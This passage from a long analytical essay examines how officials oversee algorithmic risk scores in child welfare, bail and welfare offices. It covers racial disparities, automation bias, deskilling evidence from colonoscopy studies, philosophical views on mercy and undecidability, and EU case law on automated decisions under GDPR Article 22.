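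The label "mandatory" was misleading, since supervisors overrode about a quarter of these recommendations in one early study, according to the county. The county also acknowledges interviews by Kawakami and colleagues in which some workers said they felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. Rouvroy described similar pressures, but many workers in this office disagreed with the tool anyway.

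### When the tool showed the wrong score

A software fault let researchers see whether the workers could tell good advice from bad. For more than a year after the launch, database queries sometimes returned zeros where a family's records contained something else, so the tool calculated some scores from false information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen, using about 11,800 reports from before and after the launch.

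Workers did take the tool into account. Before it existed, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards 71%. The overall rate of investigation stayed around 45%, probably because the county could not afford more investigations, so the tool mainly changed which families workers investigated.

But the workers did not follow the displayed score blindly. Among cases displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and only about 30% of the others. They also resisted some false alarms. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory but only 57% of those the tool had labelled this way by mistake, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to close a case with that label.

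This is the best field evidence that officials can catch a tool's errors, but a later paper by the same researchers, with nearly the same title, makes it less reassuring. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova confirm that workers caught many cases where the score was too low, but they are more doubtful about cases given the mandatory label by mistake. Workers seem to have investigated these more often than similar cases without the label, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services for the family. The researchers consider this a hint of automation bias, although there were only 41 such cases, too few to be sure.

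Another possible explanation is that some recommendations were harder to refuse. Workers who thought a score was too low could start an investigation without asking anyone, but those who thought a mandatory label was wrong had to persuade a supervisor. If workers corrected the tool well in the first situation and less well in the second, this difference could be the reason, as Rouvroy would expect. The 41 cases don't show whether this or automation bias was the cause.

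The fault depended partly on the family's circumstances, and families with falsely low scores were at higher risk. Among investigated cases in the 11 to 15 range, more than half of the families with falsely low scores later received services, compared with 15% of the others. The workers could see many of the same records as the tool and hear the caller's account, so they may have noticed a troubling history that the tool had counted as zero.

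That would make it a case like Meehl's professor with the broken leg, where a person knows a plain fact that the formula has missed. People who can spot a malfunction are valuable, but they may still be unable to improve on a tool that works. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), an earlier version of the bail study, notes that the research on the hotline can't measure how discretion affects the accuracy of decisions. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because most of the judges did worse than a working algorithm, while the hotline's workers corrected a broken one.

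Participants in laboratory experiments often fail even at this simpler task. A policy brief on human oversight (Walter, 2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which people could neither identify nor improve incorrect recommendations. The participants presumably had no caller to listen to or case records to search.

### Racial disparities at the hotline

About half of the neglect reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of residents are Black. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked what would happen if the tool decided alone. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the tool's decisions would have been racially biased, and workers reduced the bias by overriding them.

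Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison. They imagined using the same number of investigations as the workers, but on the cases the tool scored highest.

| Who decides | Investigated, if a Black child was involved | Investigated, other cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

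Workers who used the tool had a smaller racial gap in their decisions than the tool alone would have produced, because they also relied on other information, such as the allegation itself. Their gap was the same as that of workers without the tool. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the score more readily for one race than another.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the last row describes the tool deciding alone, which the county never intended. They compare workers' decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, workers investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among the highest-risk reports, where the default is usually to investigate, the gap fell by 6 points, or about 65%.

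These results suggest that pressure to comply made decisions more equal, partly because the default applies to every family above the threshold. Workers may have been more willing to give high-risk white families the benefit of the doubt, but they now needed a supervisor's approval to do so. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool disproportionately added high-risk white families to those investigated. The gap therefore narrowed partly because more white families were investigated, which does not spare Black families unnecessary investigations.

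Children of both races may still have benefited. The share of reports that workers closed and that were followed by a removal within six months fell by 22% among white children and 11% among Black children. Unnecessary investigations also became less common overall, but the trend for the highest-risk families depends on what counts as unnecessary. In this group, investigations that found no maltreatment fell, while those that didn't lead to foster care rose.

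It is not obvious why Fogliato and colleagues saw no change in the gap when Rittenhouse and colleagues did. One likely reason is that the earlier study had much less data, and its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fall of three points. For cases that the tool would have labelled mandatory, its estimate is in the same direction as the later study's.

There are also reasons to be careful with the later study. In the yearly figures, the overall gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then grew again, although the reduction among high-risk reports lasted. The published estimate of the reduction for the highest-risk reports is smaller than the 83% in the county's 2024 review, which used an earlier draft. Two of the three authors disclose that they built the tool under contract with the county, and they acknowledge that part of the unexplained racial gap remains.

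A default may not be necessary to reduce disparities. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, Grimon and Mills gave some child welfare workers in Colorado access to a score without a default. Racial disparities also fell, but mainly for low-risk children. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Only about 4% of the children in that system were Black, so the result may not hold in a county like Allegheny.

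### Race and overrides in court

Judges' discretion seems to have had the opposite effect in Kentucky. In 2019, before she studied the state's recommendations, Albright found that the racial gap in incarceration widened after the reform. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that this happened partly because judges overrode recommendations more often for Black defendants and partly because judges in whiter counties followed them more closely.

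Differences between counties can produce a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose the recommendation is lenient for every defendant in two counties. In the first county, 80 defendants are white and 20 are Black, and judges follow the recommendation 70% of the time. In the second, 20 are white and 80 are Black, and judges follow it 40% of the time.

| | White defendants given lenient bail | Black defendants given lenient bail |
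|---|---|---|
| Whiter county | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| Other county | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| Both counties | 64 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

More uniform compliance with the recommendations would remove the 18-point gap, which is an argument for some pressure on judges to comply when a recommendation is lenient and reasonably sound. Better training on bias would not remove the gap, and looking for prejudice in a single courtroom would not reveal its cause.

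Stevenson and Doleac's research on Virginia sentencing also gives reason to doubt that discretion protects disadvantaged defendants, because Black defendants there received harsher sentences than others with the same risk score. Fogliato and colleagues cite this research as one of several studies in which risk tools did not produce the large reductions in incarceration that reformers expected, largely because judges varied so much in how closely they followed the recommendations.

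Riley notes that judges' overrides can put older defendants at a disadvantage as well as Black ones. The disadvantage to older defendants is harder to condemn, because risk tools often count youth against a defendant, as Pennsylvania's did, while many people see youth as a reason for leniency. If judges override the tool to spare young defendants, older ones with the same score will be treated more harshly by comparison. This would appear in statistics as a disparity by age, but deciding whether it was unfair requires a view about blame and maturity.

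The bail study tests more directly whether accuracy and racial fairness conflict. In their 2022 version, Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who were worse at predicting misconduct widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. The better judges generally narrowed the gap, though they did not eliminate it. The weaker judges' lower accuracy therefore does not appear to come from a deliberate effort to treat racial groups more equally. In that city, at least, the overrides that hurt accuracy tended to hurt fairness as well.

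### People overseeing a discriminatory algorithm

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people asked to guard against discrimination would let it through. In an online experiment, human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from a pool of applicants. They received recommendations from an AI system that the researchers had programmed to be either fair or discriminatory.

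In a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, about 1,400 professionals from Italy and Germany followed an AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the biased system. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, so replacing the algorithm helped more than relying on its human supervisors, but only against gender bias.

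A 2024 Commission article, published by the EU Policy Lab, says that the participants "largely ignored AI advice", which may be consistent with their following it in 55% of cases. If each decision was a choice between two applicants, someone who never looked at the advice would still agree with it about half the time. In that case, the participants were acting on their own preferences rather than deferring to the biased system, and those preferences were no better at producing fair outcomes.

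They may have failed to resist the biased system partly because discrimination is rarely visible in a single recommendation. A manager who sees the software rank one man above one woman can't tell whether it generally ranks men higher. She might notice after a hundred recommendations if she kept count, but most managers don't. The workers in Allegheny County had an easier task, because a family's records could show that its score was wrong. Officials may therefore be reasonably good at catching mistakes about individuals but poor at catching unfairness between groups, which an auditor with all the data could find more easily.

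### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably whether the person has relevant information that the tool lacks, and can use it well. The hotline workers hear the caller, while the tool works from records. Bail judges also have information that the algorithm lacks, but most seem to have used it badly, so extra information alone is not enough. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal and co-authors in which an algorithm's predictions did not make radiologists' decisions more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information.

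Studies also differ in the outcome they measure. Researchers can check a bail decision against missed court dates and arrests because the law tells judges to consider only those. The welfare office has no such rule. An official who pays people facing eviction even when there is a 28% chance that the claim is wrong will make more wrong payments than the algorithm. A study that counted only wrong payments would rate her as unskilled, although she chose to accept that risk. Similarly, Fogliato and colleagues describe research on ordering stock in which store managers considered handling costs that the algorithm ignored, so an override that looked wasteful by the algorithm's standard could be good for the business.

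The third difficulty is that the measured outcome may be biased. The Allegheny tool predicts removals, which depend on what caseworkers and courts do as well as how dangerous the home is. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite Michigan research by Baron and co-authors that found calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

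A bias of this size could make a fair worker look incompetent. Suppose 100 Black families and 100 white families are equally dangerous, but caseworkers would remove children from 31 of the Black families and 20 of the white ones. The hotline can investigate only 100 families. A tool that predicts removals accurately would choose all the Black families, and 31 investigations would end in removal. If a worker chose 50 families from each group instead, about 25 or 26 would. By the usual measure, her overrides would make the decisions less accurate, even though she only avoided repeating the caseworkers' bias. Rouvroy's employability example has the same structure.

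The first version of Allegheny County's tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county later dropped this outcome because high scores could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Hostile neighbours, for example, might repeatedly report a family that wasn't dangerous. Workers who overrode those scores could therefore have been right even when another report followed.

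Bias in the measured outcomes probably doesn't explain the bail results. Arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, so an algorithm that predicts them could reproduce biased policing. But Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only failures to appear in court. Courts can also make it easier or harder to appear, for example by when they schedule hearings, but that seems unlikely to make nine in ten judges look worse than the algorithm.

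Overrides are therefore most likely to help when the official has noticed a checkable fact about the person that the tool didn't use, and least likely when the official relies on a general impression. A rule that makes all overrides equally difficult discourages the useful ones as much as the others. Requiring a supervisor's approval could in principle work better, if supervisors asked what the official knew that the tool hadn't taken into account.

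### Fairness to groups and justice to one person

Most of this research on fairness compares rates, such as the shares of Black and white families that workers investigate. Equal treatment across groups matters a great deal, and only statistics can show whether an office provides it. But an office can equalise its rates and still treat individual families unjustly. If the hotline investigated ten more white families chosen at random, the racial gap would shrink, but those ten families would face an intrusive investigation for reasons that had nothing to do with them.

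Departures can each be justified and still favour one group overall. Suppose a welfare official pays a claimant at once because he has shown her an eviction notice. Most people would think she did right by him. But if she asks about housing only when a claimant speaks her language fluently, she will miss many immigrants with identical notices. This is selective adherence, and nobody could detect it from the files of the people she helped.

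Requiring an official to give reasons helps her treat an individual fairly, because she has to connect her decision to that person's case. It does much less for equality between groups, because she writes nothing about the claimants she never questioned. An office that wants both needs to collect statistics on who benefits from overrides and to let officials act on facts that no statistic contains. Even if the racial gap across the county shrinks, a family that the hotline's tool has wrongly labelled high-risk still needs a worker who reads the records, sees the mistake and is willing to take it to a supervisor.

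## Uncertainty, mercy and the loss of skill

When a hotline worker rejects a score because she thinks the family's records are wrong, researchers can later check whether she was right. Such a check would miss the losses of undecidability, mercy and skill that Rouvroy predicted in her Council of Europe report. An office could lose all three while its error rate stayed the same or fell.

### What "hold" leaves out

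The welfare office's software gives claim F a 28% chance of being wrong. Suppose the claimant's sister has left a violent husband and has been sleeping on the sofa for two months. The benefit is lower if another adult belongs to the household, and the people who wrote that rule did not think about guests like her.

The official may also doubt whether the 28% probability is accurate. It could come from 25 similar claims, of which seven were wrong, or from 2,500, of which 700 were wrong. A standard calculation gives a plausible range for the true rate of 14% to 48% based on the smaller sample, and 26% to 30% based on the larger one. Even the larger sample may be of little help in judging a claim from someone whose sister is staying on the sofa.

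Undecidability is different because more data would not resolve it. The official could know everything about the sister and still not know whether she belongs to the household. The official has to give an answer and take responsibility for it.

The office's 20% threshold turns the probability into "hold", and the official sees the same word however many claims the estimate came from. The official also can't tell from the word that someone had to decide what a household is. The software learned which claims were wrong from files in which earlier officials had made that decision, so if they usually counted guests as household members, claimants with guests will have higher scores.

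If the official must decide at once, doubt about the probability does not change the expected costs, because her best estimate is 28% either way. The doubt matters if the office can gather more evidence first. If twelve more similar claims all proved sound, the estimate from the small sample would fall to 19%, below the threshold, while the estimate from the larger sample would hardly change.

The choice of model is another source of uncertainty. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models to predict whom a selective American university would admit. The models were about equally accurate, but they put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the admissions officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random. The choice of model hardly affected an applicant's chances, even when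 the models disagreed substantially.

That is reassuring about experienced staff who read essays and recommendation letters and have no cut-off to apply. The officers may also have had little use for a score that predicted what people like them would decide. If the university had automatically rejected everyone in the bottom half, some applicants would have lost their chance only because the university happened to use one model rather than the other.

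### Derrida's judge

Rouvroy's passage on judges closely follows Derrida's essay "Force of Law", which began as a lecture in 1989, though she does not name him. Derrida separates law, a system of rules that people can apply and calculate with, from justice, which concerns one particular person and which no rule can guarantee. He thinks a judge acts arbitrarily if she ignores the rules, but he would not call her decision free if she merely applies them like a calculating machine. She has to respect the rule and also judge afresh that it should apply here, before she knows everything relevant, because the person in front of her needs an answer.

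For Derrida, undecidability remains in a decision even after someone has made it, so software cannot remove it from claim F. Somebody still settles whether the sister counts, even if that person is a programmer who has never heard of her. Rouvroy's wording allows for this, since she writes that "the very concept" of undecidability disappears. On this reading, the danger is that officials stop noticing that there is a question to decide.

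Derrida gives no test for telling an undecidable case from one an official has not thought through. An official who cannot explain an override might always claim that no rule settled the case.

A critic can also object that every rule hides uncertainty. A law that pays pensions from the age of 66 treats a teenager the same as someone who turns 66 tomorrow. Judges may work in a similar way. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites research by Dhami and Ayton on bail in Britain, in which simple decision trees with a few cues accurately modelled judges' decisions. If judges already rely on a handful of facts, an algorithm may take little away from them. But a good overall fit, like an acceptance rate, mostly reflects the easy cases, so a simple model can match most of a judge's decisions even if she thinks hard about the few it gets wrong.

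Rouvroy's defenders can reply that a judge can reopen a rule. If the claimant appeals, the judge might hold that a guest fleeing violence is not part of the household, and other claimants could then rely on the judge's reasons. But an official who overrides the software changes only one payment, and the software will probably recommend "hold" again for the next claimant who has a sister staying with them.

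This difference is real, but it depends more on the official's position than on the software. A clerk with a printed rulebook can't rewrite it either, while Kentucky's legislature could have changed its cut-off at any time. A hard case needs to reach someone who can change the rule, and a recommendation makes that less likely if the official accepts it without seeing anything to pass on.

### Why mercy resists a figure

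Mercy means treating someone less harshly than the rules allow. If the sister doesn't count as part of the household, paying claim F in full is merely correct. If she does count, and the claimant knew this and failed to report her, the office may impose a penalty or let the matter go. An official who lets it go because the claimant was frightened for her sister is showing mercy.

Mercy would become a different kind of act if it rested on a figure. If the official argued that the penalty would do this claimant 1.6 times the usual harm, anyone else who would suffer that much could demand the same treatment. A merciful official is responding to one person, and she need not think that she owes that person leniency, let alone everyone with the same number.

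Philosophers disagree about whether an official should ever show mercy. Jeffrie Murphy poses a dilemma in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), which he wrote with Jean Hampton. If the claimant's circumstances make the penalty too harsh, justice already requires a lighter one, and mercy adds nothing. If they don't, leniency departs from justice, which a public official has no right to do. Murphy thinks mercy makes more sense in private dealings, where a creditor can forgive a debt because the money is his. The welfare official would be giving away the public's money.

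*Equity and Mercy* (Martha Nussbaum, 1993) is more sympathetic to mercy. Drawing on Seneca, Nussbaum compares a merciful judge to the reader of a novel, who follows how a person came to act and what obstacles she faced. The reader may still condemn the act but be less eager to punish it. On this view, an official could write down the reasons for mercy, but they would describe a person's life and include no number to compare with a score. Rouvroy's description of clemency as an "unforeseeable impulse" makes it sound more arbitrary than it has to be.

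Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends a related idea called individual justice, which requires someone to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can serve this aim, because a predictive model, however accurate, works by generalising from earlier cases. Binns (2019) had noted that individual justice contradicts "individual fairness", a standard in machine learning that usually means treating similar people similarly and therefore requires comparing them.

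The official still owes the claimant individual justice, so the concept fits the forgiven penalty less well than it fits the question of whether the sister counts. Both decisions are hard to justify with figures. But even a duty to give reasons in words makes mercy somewhat harder, because a reviewer will ask whether the official would do the same for the next claimant. Some institutions impose no such duty. American presidents can pardon people, and juries can acquit them, without giving reasons.

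An official whose mercy goes unrecorded may show it most readily to claimants whose stories resemble her own, since people probably find it easier to imagine lives like their own. Claimants she refuses would struggle to complain, because she never owed them mercy and didn't compare them with anyone. Binns himself notes that people may apply human judgment unevenly, so that some receive more individual justice than others.

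Court data show that judges are more lenient towards some defendants than others, but do not show that this is because those defendants resemble them. Lee and colleagues, summarising Stevenson and Doleac's research, report that judges in Virginia were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. Few of those judges can have been young, and they may well have thought that youth reduces blame.

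If an office keeps statistics on who benefits from overrides, it could count acts of leniency too, without asking the official to justify them.

### Stiegler and the knowledge in the machine

Stiegler uses "proletarianisation" (the English text of Rouvroy's report has "proletarisation") to mean losing knowledge, not money. He takes the idea from Marx's account of factories. Once engineers had built a weaver's knowledge into a loom, the worker who tended it no longer needed that knowledge and eventually lost it. Stiegler, whose 2015 book *La société automatique* Rouvroy cites, extends this to consumers and even to experts. One of his examples is Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, who admitted to Congress in 2008 that he had found a flaw in his understanding of how markets worked.

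*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) separates several risks that this idea treats as one. Deskilling means gradually losing an ability. Never-skilling means failing to develop it because the software does the work that would have taught it. Mis-skilling means learning something false from the software's mistakes. Rouvroy describes deskilling, since she expects the ability to fade from disuse. Over twenty years, never-skilling could damage a welfare office more than deskilling, because the officials who learned the job without software will retire.

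### What happened to the colonoscopists

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of 27.6 years of experience, at four centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The centres then switched the software on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

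The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. The fall remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested the same worry by following 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

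| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | Without it, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in unaided performance for either group. They suggest that the effect in Poland may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The experienced Norwegians may also have had little to lose, since the software had not helped them. The trial is not conclusive, because its margin of error for experienced doctors would allow a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

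The Polish result may have explanations other than a loss of skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

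The table also shows that, even with the software on, the Polish doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, though this difference could be due to chance. Something besides a loss of unaided skill may therefore have lowered detection, whether or not the software was on. A change in patients could be one cause, since Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more people from the waiting list. The fall was also largest at the centres that had started with the highest detection rates, which would happen if those rates had been unusually high by chance.

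*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result. But the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not fall at all.

Some doctors question whether the loss would matter. In their letter on the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less at what the software does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the examination. They think this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. They recommend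 regular practice with the software switched off.

### Experiments with people who lose their assistant

Laboratory experiments can rule out explanations such as waiting lists and tired doctors, though they last minutes instead of months. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a chatbot that already had the answers to a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. These participants solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% among people who had worked alone. Part of the gap arose because weak participants could pass the entry requirement by copying the chatbot's answers. In a second experiment that corrected this, the figures were 71% and 77%.

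Most participants with the chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference. But it fits the results of *Borrowed or kept?* (2026), which assigned people a method. Those told to adopt AI output during a writing task reasoned worse without it twenty minutes later than people who had never used it. Those who had to commit to their own position first showed no such deficit. Douglas County's teams discussed each report before opening the score, which may have given them some similar protection.

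Not every experiment finds a loss of skill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a game with AI help had no reliable advantage once they played alone, but no group did significantly worse than people who had never had help. The fraction experiments are also better evidence of people failing to gain a skill (never-skilling) than of people losing one (deskilling), because the people who worked alone got more practice.

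### How far this applies to officials

None of these studies tested whether working with a score makes officials worse at judging cases. The closest evidence is about the benefits of having a score and comes from the Colorado experiment in *Better Together?*, where hospital stays for child injuries fell by 21% when child welfare workers had access to one. Grimon and Mills mention deskilling as a concern and call for longer-term research.

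Officials might lose less skill than the doctors or the people solving fractions. A risk score replaces only part of a caseworker's job, and she still has to read the report and talk to colleagues. Pennsylvania's judges ignored their tool, so it could hardly have weakened their skills. Some skills may also matter little, since 90% of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study predicted misconduct less well than the algorithm.

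But officials have fewer chances than doctors to notice a decline. A laboratory can examine a growth that a doctor removes, whereas a judge never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved. Many officials also see a recommendation in every case, so their managers can't observe how they perform without one. The skill at risk may be interviewing rather than prediction. An official who stops interviewing claimants because the score is usually right could forget how to draw out the facts she needs to correct the software, such as the sister on the sofa.

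### What an office could measure

Skill is the easiest of these losses to measure. The welfare office could sample a random tenth of files before the software arrives, and at intervals afterwards remove the recommendation from another random tenth. It could then check every claim in each sample, including those the official paid. Comparison with a few offices without the software would show whether other changes had caused any decline. Results with the software switched on can't replace this test. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles with AI help overestimated how well they later did alone. The office should also test new recruits separately, because they may never learn to judge claims without the software.

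An office can also measure uncertainty about a probability by running two equally accurate models on the same claims and counting how many recommendations differ. It could then repeat Lee and colleagues' experiment by randomly choosing which model's recommendation the official sees. If payments closely follow the recommendation shown, some claimants are waiting for rent money because of an arbitrary choice of model.

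An office can measure leniency but not mercy. It could introduce the software, or a duty to give figures, in randomly chosen branches and compare how often officials there and in other branches waive penalties for similar claimants. A lower rate in the chosen branches would support Rouvroy, but the office could not tell from the rates whether officials had waived penalties out of compassion, favouritism or haste, or how much leniency there ought to be.

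An office cannot count undecidable cases, because people would disagree about which ones qualify. It could still record how often staff refer a question about a rule's meaning to someone who can change the rule, and how often the rule then changes. If referrals stopped soon after the software arrived, a manager could reread a sample of accepted recommendations and look for questions like the one about the sister.

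## When the law treats advice as the decision

A welfare office has little reason to look for such losses unless someone can hold it accountable. Most legal safeguards apply only when a machine made the decision, so an institution can try to avoid them by calling the software's output a recommendation and having a person approve it. Whether this works depends on what each law counts as a human decision.

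Suppose a clerk at the welfare office receives 100 recommendations in a week, 80 to pay a claim and 20 to hold it. She accepts 99 with a click each and refuses one hold, for which she has to write an explanation. Her record would look the same whether she read every file and mostly agreed with the software or opened only the file she refused. Under some laws, how carefully she reviewed the files is decisive, while others give more weight to how much the software affected the claimants.

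### "Solely automated" in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that changes their legal position or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if legislation authorises it and protects the people affected, or if those people explicitly consent. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when a decision involved assessing someone's behaviour.

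In 2017, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would have let the office escape Article 22 with one click per file. Their guidelines, as Rijo notes, require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". According to a 2019 ICO summary, the reviewer also needs the "authority and competence" to go against the recommendation. By this test, the careful clerk makes all 100 decisions herself and the hasty clerk makes only one. Her written explanation shows that she thought about that claim, but it doesn't help the 99 people whose files she never opened.

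The Council of Europe's revised treaty, Convention 108+, also uses the word "solely", but it gives people only the right to have their views considered. An office could comply by considering a letter from the claimant and then following the software. The treaty's right to learn the reasoning behind data processing is broader because it applies whether or not a person signed the decision, so a claimant could use it against either clerk. In 2025, too few countries had ratified the treaty for it to take effect.

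### A credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that predict how likely people are to repay loans. One lender turned down a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its business partners made the actual decisions.

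This was a strong version of the defence that software only advises, because SCHUFA had supplied a prediction without recommending that the loan be refused, and the lender was free to choose its own threshold. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ challenged that decision in a Wiesbaden court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

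The defence failed. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, reasons roughly as follows:

1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. SCHUFA calculates the score by automated profiling, so that decision is solely automated.
3. The score significantly affects the person if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

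The score was therefore itself a decision, made before any bank employee acted. The Court also worried about leaving people without protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judgment still allowed credit scoring, but SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions in Article 22. The law firm Michalsons reports that the Wiesbaden court then had to decide whether German law provided one. The CJEU also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

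### How strongly is "strongly"?

The Court did not define "almost all cases" as a percentage. The phrase allows some departures, but if the welfare office rejected one recommendation in 100, the law would probably still treat its recommendations as decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court's conclusion rested on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about banks, so a court could reach a different conclusion about another recipient.

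It is less obvious which of the clerk's decisions a court should count. The finding about banks concerned only scores that were too low. If the court likewise counted only recommendations to hold, the clerk followed 19 of 20, or 95%. Her overall acceptance rate could hide how often she rejected such recommendations. If the software had advised only two holds and she had refused one, she would still have accepted 99 of 100 recommendations overall, but only half of the recommendations to hold.

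Lawyers also disagree about whether it matters how carefully the recipient thinks. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering banks whose employees take part in decisions but almost always follow the score. According to a commentary published by Mondaq, Article 22 does not apply if someone at the bank really deliberates before deciding. Both could be right, because the bank's refusal can be a human decision even if SCHUFA's score is an automated one.

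The careful clerk could still object that she does not draw strongly on the software, because she would have held the same 19 claims without it. The Court did not settle whether the recommendation has to cause the outcome or only match it, but its finding was about matching, which is much easier to prove. An office that wanted to show its clerks were independent would need a record of what they thought before they saw the recommendation.

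It is also unclear whether the judgment applies when the same organisation produces the recommendation and takes the decision. The judgment would apply fairly directly if the welfare office bought its scores from a company like SCHUFA. If the office ran its own software, the worry about missing explanations would be weaker, because the claimant could ask the office about both steps. The Court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't require two organisations, but a national court would have to extend the judgment to cover an office that uses its own recommendations.

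### Later rulings, and a proposal to rewrite Article 22

The CJEU has since strengthened people's right to an explanation when Article 22 applies. In a case described in Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a customer, CK, could not get a mobile phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The company refused to explain the logic in detail and called its algorithm a trade secret. In February 2025 the Court held that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. According to Rijo, a company that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to the authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

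*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) concludes that organisations need explainable AI to meet these duties. An explanation of the software would help CK more than it would help the clerk's claimants, who may also want to know why the clerk agreed with its recommendation.

National regulators have begun to apply the SCHUFA judgment too. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, from datenschutz notizen, reports 2025 decisions from Austria and Hamburg. The Austrian authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on one person's scores for use in automated decisions without the complainant's consent.

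The largest penalty so far came in August 2026, when the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the case. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software automatically deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports that, under the ruling, human review would have to be effective and able to change the outcome. Uber has appealed. Because the regulator found no meaningful review at all, the case offers little guidance on a clerk who reviews files and nearly always agrees with the software.

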